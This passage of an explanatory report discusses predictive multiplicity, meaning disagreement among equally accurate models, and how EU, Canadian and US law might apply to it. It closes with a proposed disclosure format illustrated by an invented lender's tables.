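Legal writers have tried to apply existing laws to conflicting predictions, though lawmakers did not have such predictions in mind. The table separates the law itself from what these writers infer from it.

| Law | What it provides | What the authors infer |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems must ensure appropriate accuracy and document it, including for "specific persons or groups of persons" | Providers should measure how much good models conflict about each person |
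| Canadian human rights law | An employment practice with an adverse impact connected to a protected characteristic is discriminatory unless the employer justifies it | More arbitrary predictions for a protected group are an adverse impact |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its official commentary, as quoted in 2022 | A practice with unequal effects needs a business justification, and fails if a less unequal practice would reasonably serve as well | Lenders risk liability if they don't adopt the least discriminatory of the equally accurate models |

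Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) make the European argument in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*. The Act's high-risk systems include some used in education, employment and access to essential services. Article 15 requires these systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy", but the Act does not define that level. Article 11 and Annex IV require technical documentation for the authorities, and Article 13 requires information for deployers, the organisations that use the system.

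Frohnapfel and colleagues interpret "accuracy" broadly, as how well the system does the job its provider intended. They argue that if half of the equally good models accept a job applicant and half reject them, the models can't make a reliable prediction for that person, however high their average accuracy. They propose that providers give deployers a tool to calculate the conflict ratio, the share of equally good models that disagree with the majority about a given person. The ratio ranges from 0, when all models agree, to 0.5, when they split evenly. Deployers would involve a human when the ratio is high.

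The Act can also be read less strictly. Because it mentions "groups of persons" as an alternative to "specific persons", a provider could argue that separate figures for men and women, or for different age groups, are enough. Article 13 also requires this information only "when appropriate". Frohnapfel and colleagues acknowledge that the Act doesn't explain how to select the individuals, and that their advice to deployers goes beyond its current obligations. They present the conflict ratio as one possible way to comply. European standards bodies are still working out how to measure accuracy, and it is unclear whether their standards will cover individuals.

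The conflict ratio can't reveal errors that all the good models share, so a provider should report error rates for groups as well.

Frohnapfel and colleagues expected most of the Act's high-risk rules to apply from August 2026 or 2027, but they wrote while the EU was still debating changes to the Act. Those changes, known as the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026).

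Ganesh and colleagues make the Canadian argument with a hypothetical case. An employer in Ontario can choose between two hiring models with the same performance and the same fairness between groups. The models recommend the same people from the majority but different people from an ethnic minority. A rejected minority candidate sues.

The court would apply the three-part test that Canada's Supreme Court set out in *Moore v. British Columbia*. The candidate has to show that they have a protected characteristic, that they suffered an adverse impact, and that the characteristic was a factor in it. The second part is difficult to show because the minority gets as many jobs under either model. Ganesh and colleagues argue that the unpredictability is itself a burden, because minority candidates' results depend more on which model the employer happened to choose, which makes it harder for them than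 for majority candidates to work out which jobs to apply for and how to improve their chances.

Two groups can have the same approval rate but bear this burden unequally. For example, every retrained model might accept the same 30% of candidates in group X. In group Y, 60% of candidates might each have a 50% chance of acceptance by any one model, while no model accepts the others. Both groups have a 30% acceptance rate, but two retrained models agree on everyone in group X and disagree on 30% of group Y.

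The argument has two weak points. First, stable predictions help candidates plan only if they know something about how the model works, and most employers don't tell them. The burden is easier to see when an employer updates its model, because a candidate might gain experience that the old model scored highly, only to find that the new one gives more weight to a degree. The second weak point is the evidence for the third part of the test. Ganesh and colleagues' main experiment found more conflicting predictions for people it classified as women, while the invented case is about an ethnic minority. A court would need evidence about the particular model and group.

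Even if the candidate won on all three parts, the employer could try to justify the practice under a separate test. Ganesh and colleagues cite no real cases, and they think this is partly because the public doesn't know that the choice of model is arbitrary. They conclude that anti-discrimination law doesn't cover sector-wide rejection unrelated to a protected characteristic. To address that kind of rejection, they look to competition law, for example rules to stop a few developers from controlling the training data. But they caution that competing companies using the same training data may still reject the same people.

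The American argument concerns "less discriminatory alternatives". Suppose a lender's model is accurate but approves one racial group much less often than another. If an equally accurate model has a smaller gap, the lender can no longer say that it needs the first model to predict defaults. Black and colleagues rely on the commentary for this argument because the statute doesn't mention unequal effects. Frohnapfel and colleagues note that later work on US law suggests companies should search the Rashomon set for less discriminatory models.

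How far this duty would go depends on what "equally accurate" means. With few test cases, a lender can't show that a slightly less accurate alternative is really worse. A lender with more data could therefore defend a model that a lender with less data could not, unless the law specifies how much accuracy is worth giving up. The argument also depends on official guidance, which regulators can change without a new statute, so lenders have to check the version in force.

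### What a model disclosure should contain

These arguments don't depend on whether arbitrary decisions are wrong in themselves. An applicant, a regulator and a company that buys a model all need to know how much the model's decisions depend on chance. Ganesh proposes "multiplicity sheets" for comparing models, and Black and colleagues want developers to document their criteria and the limits of their search.

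The figures depend heavily on which models the developer compares. Frohnapfel and colleagues trained pools of 253 decision trees to predict employment from American census survey data. Pools in which every tree had the same training data had fewer conflicts than pools trained on bootstrap resamples. On the COMPAS data, ambiguity was 48% across 500 trees trained by ordinary methods and 52% across a complete list of more than two million small trees, so the ordinary methods found most of the conflicts.

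For the census data, any tree within ten percentage points of the best one's accuracy counted as equally good. With 7,000 test cases, that tolerance (ε) is wide enough to include trees that really are worse, so a disclosure should state ε and the number of test cases.

Here is what an invented lender might publish.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | The model estimates whether an applicant will repay, and the lender approves scores above 0.5 |
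| Models compared | 100, each trained on a new bootstrap resample with a new seed and one of five learning rates |
| Held fixed | Features and type of model, because staff must be able to explain refusals |
| Tolerance ε | Error at most 1 percentage point above the best model's 14.7%, on 10,000 held-out applications; 92 models qualified |
| Deployed model | 15.0% error; it had the smallest approval gap between groups, which a second held-out sample confirmed |
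| Conflicting cases | If more than 20% of the qualifying models contradict the majority, a loan officer decides within five working days without seeing the score |
| Check on reviewers | A second officer independently decides one in ten of these cases, and the lender publishes how often the two disagree |

A second table gives the measures of disagreement for the whole test set and for each group.

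| Measure | All applicants | Group X (7,000) | Group Y (3,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average disagreement between two qualifying models | 6.0% | 5.1% | 8.1% |
| Ambiguity: at least one qualifying model would change the decision | 18.0% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| Discrepancy: decisions changed by the one replacement that changes most | 9.0% | 7.5% | 12.5% |
| Conflict ratio above 0.2, so a loan officer decides | 10.0% | 8.5% | 13.5% |

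The lender needs to publish the average in the first row as well as the two worst-case measures below it. The last row uses what Frohnapfel and colleagues call δ-ambiguity, the share of people whose conflict ratio is above a chosen level δ. With δ at 0, it equals ordinary ambiguity, which is 40% in the five-model example. With δ at 0.3, it falls to 20%, because the models split three to two only on persons 8 and 9.

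The group columns show that loan officers decide 595 cases from group X and 405 from group Y, and that an applicant from group Y is about 1.6 times as likely to wait for a review. The lender should publish approval rates and waiting times for the reviewed cases by group. Otherwise it could report that it withholds unreliable predictions while the applicants don't get a loan. Meyer and colleagues observe that withholding a decision often amounts to the negative outcome, because nobody acts on the application.

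Ganesh and colleagues point out that training 100 models is practical for a lender with tabular data, but not for a company whose model analyses video interviews. Such a company could train ten models and publish that number. Even if all ten agreed about an applicant, the company shouldn't describe the decision as certain.

Disclosure also has limits. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) argues that a developer can choose among good models in bad faith to get the answer it wants, and that many disclosure rules would not expose this.

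Person 8 needs less detail than a regulator. A letter could explain that 37 of 92 comparable models would have approved the loan and that a loan officer therefore decided the case, and then give the officer's reasons. It should also explain that 37 out of 92 is not person 8's chance of repaying.
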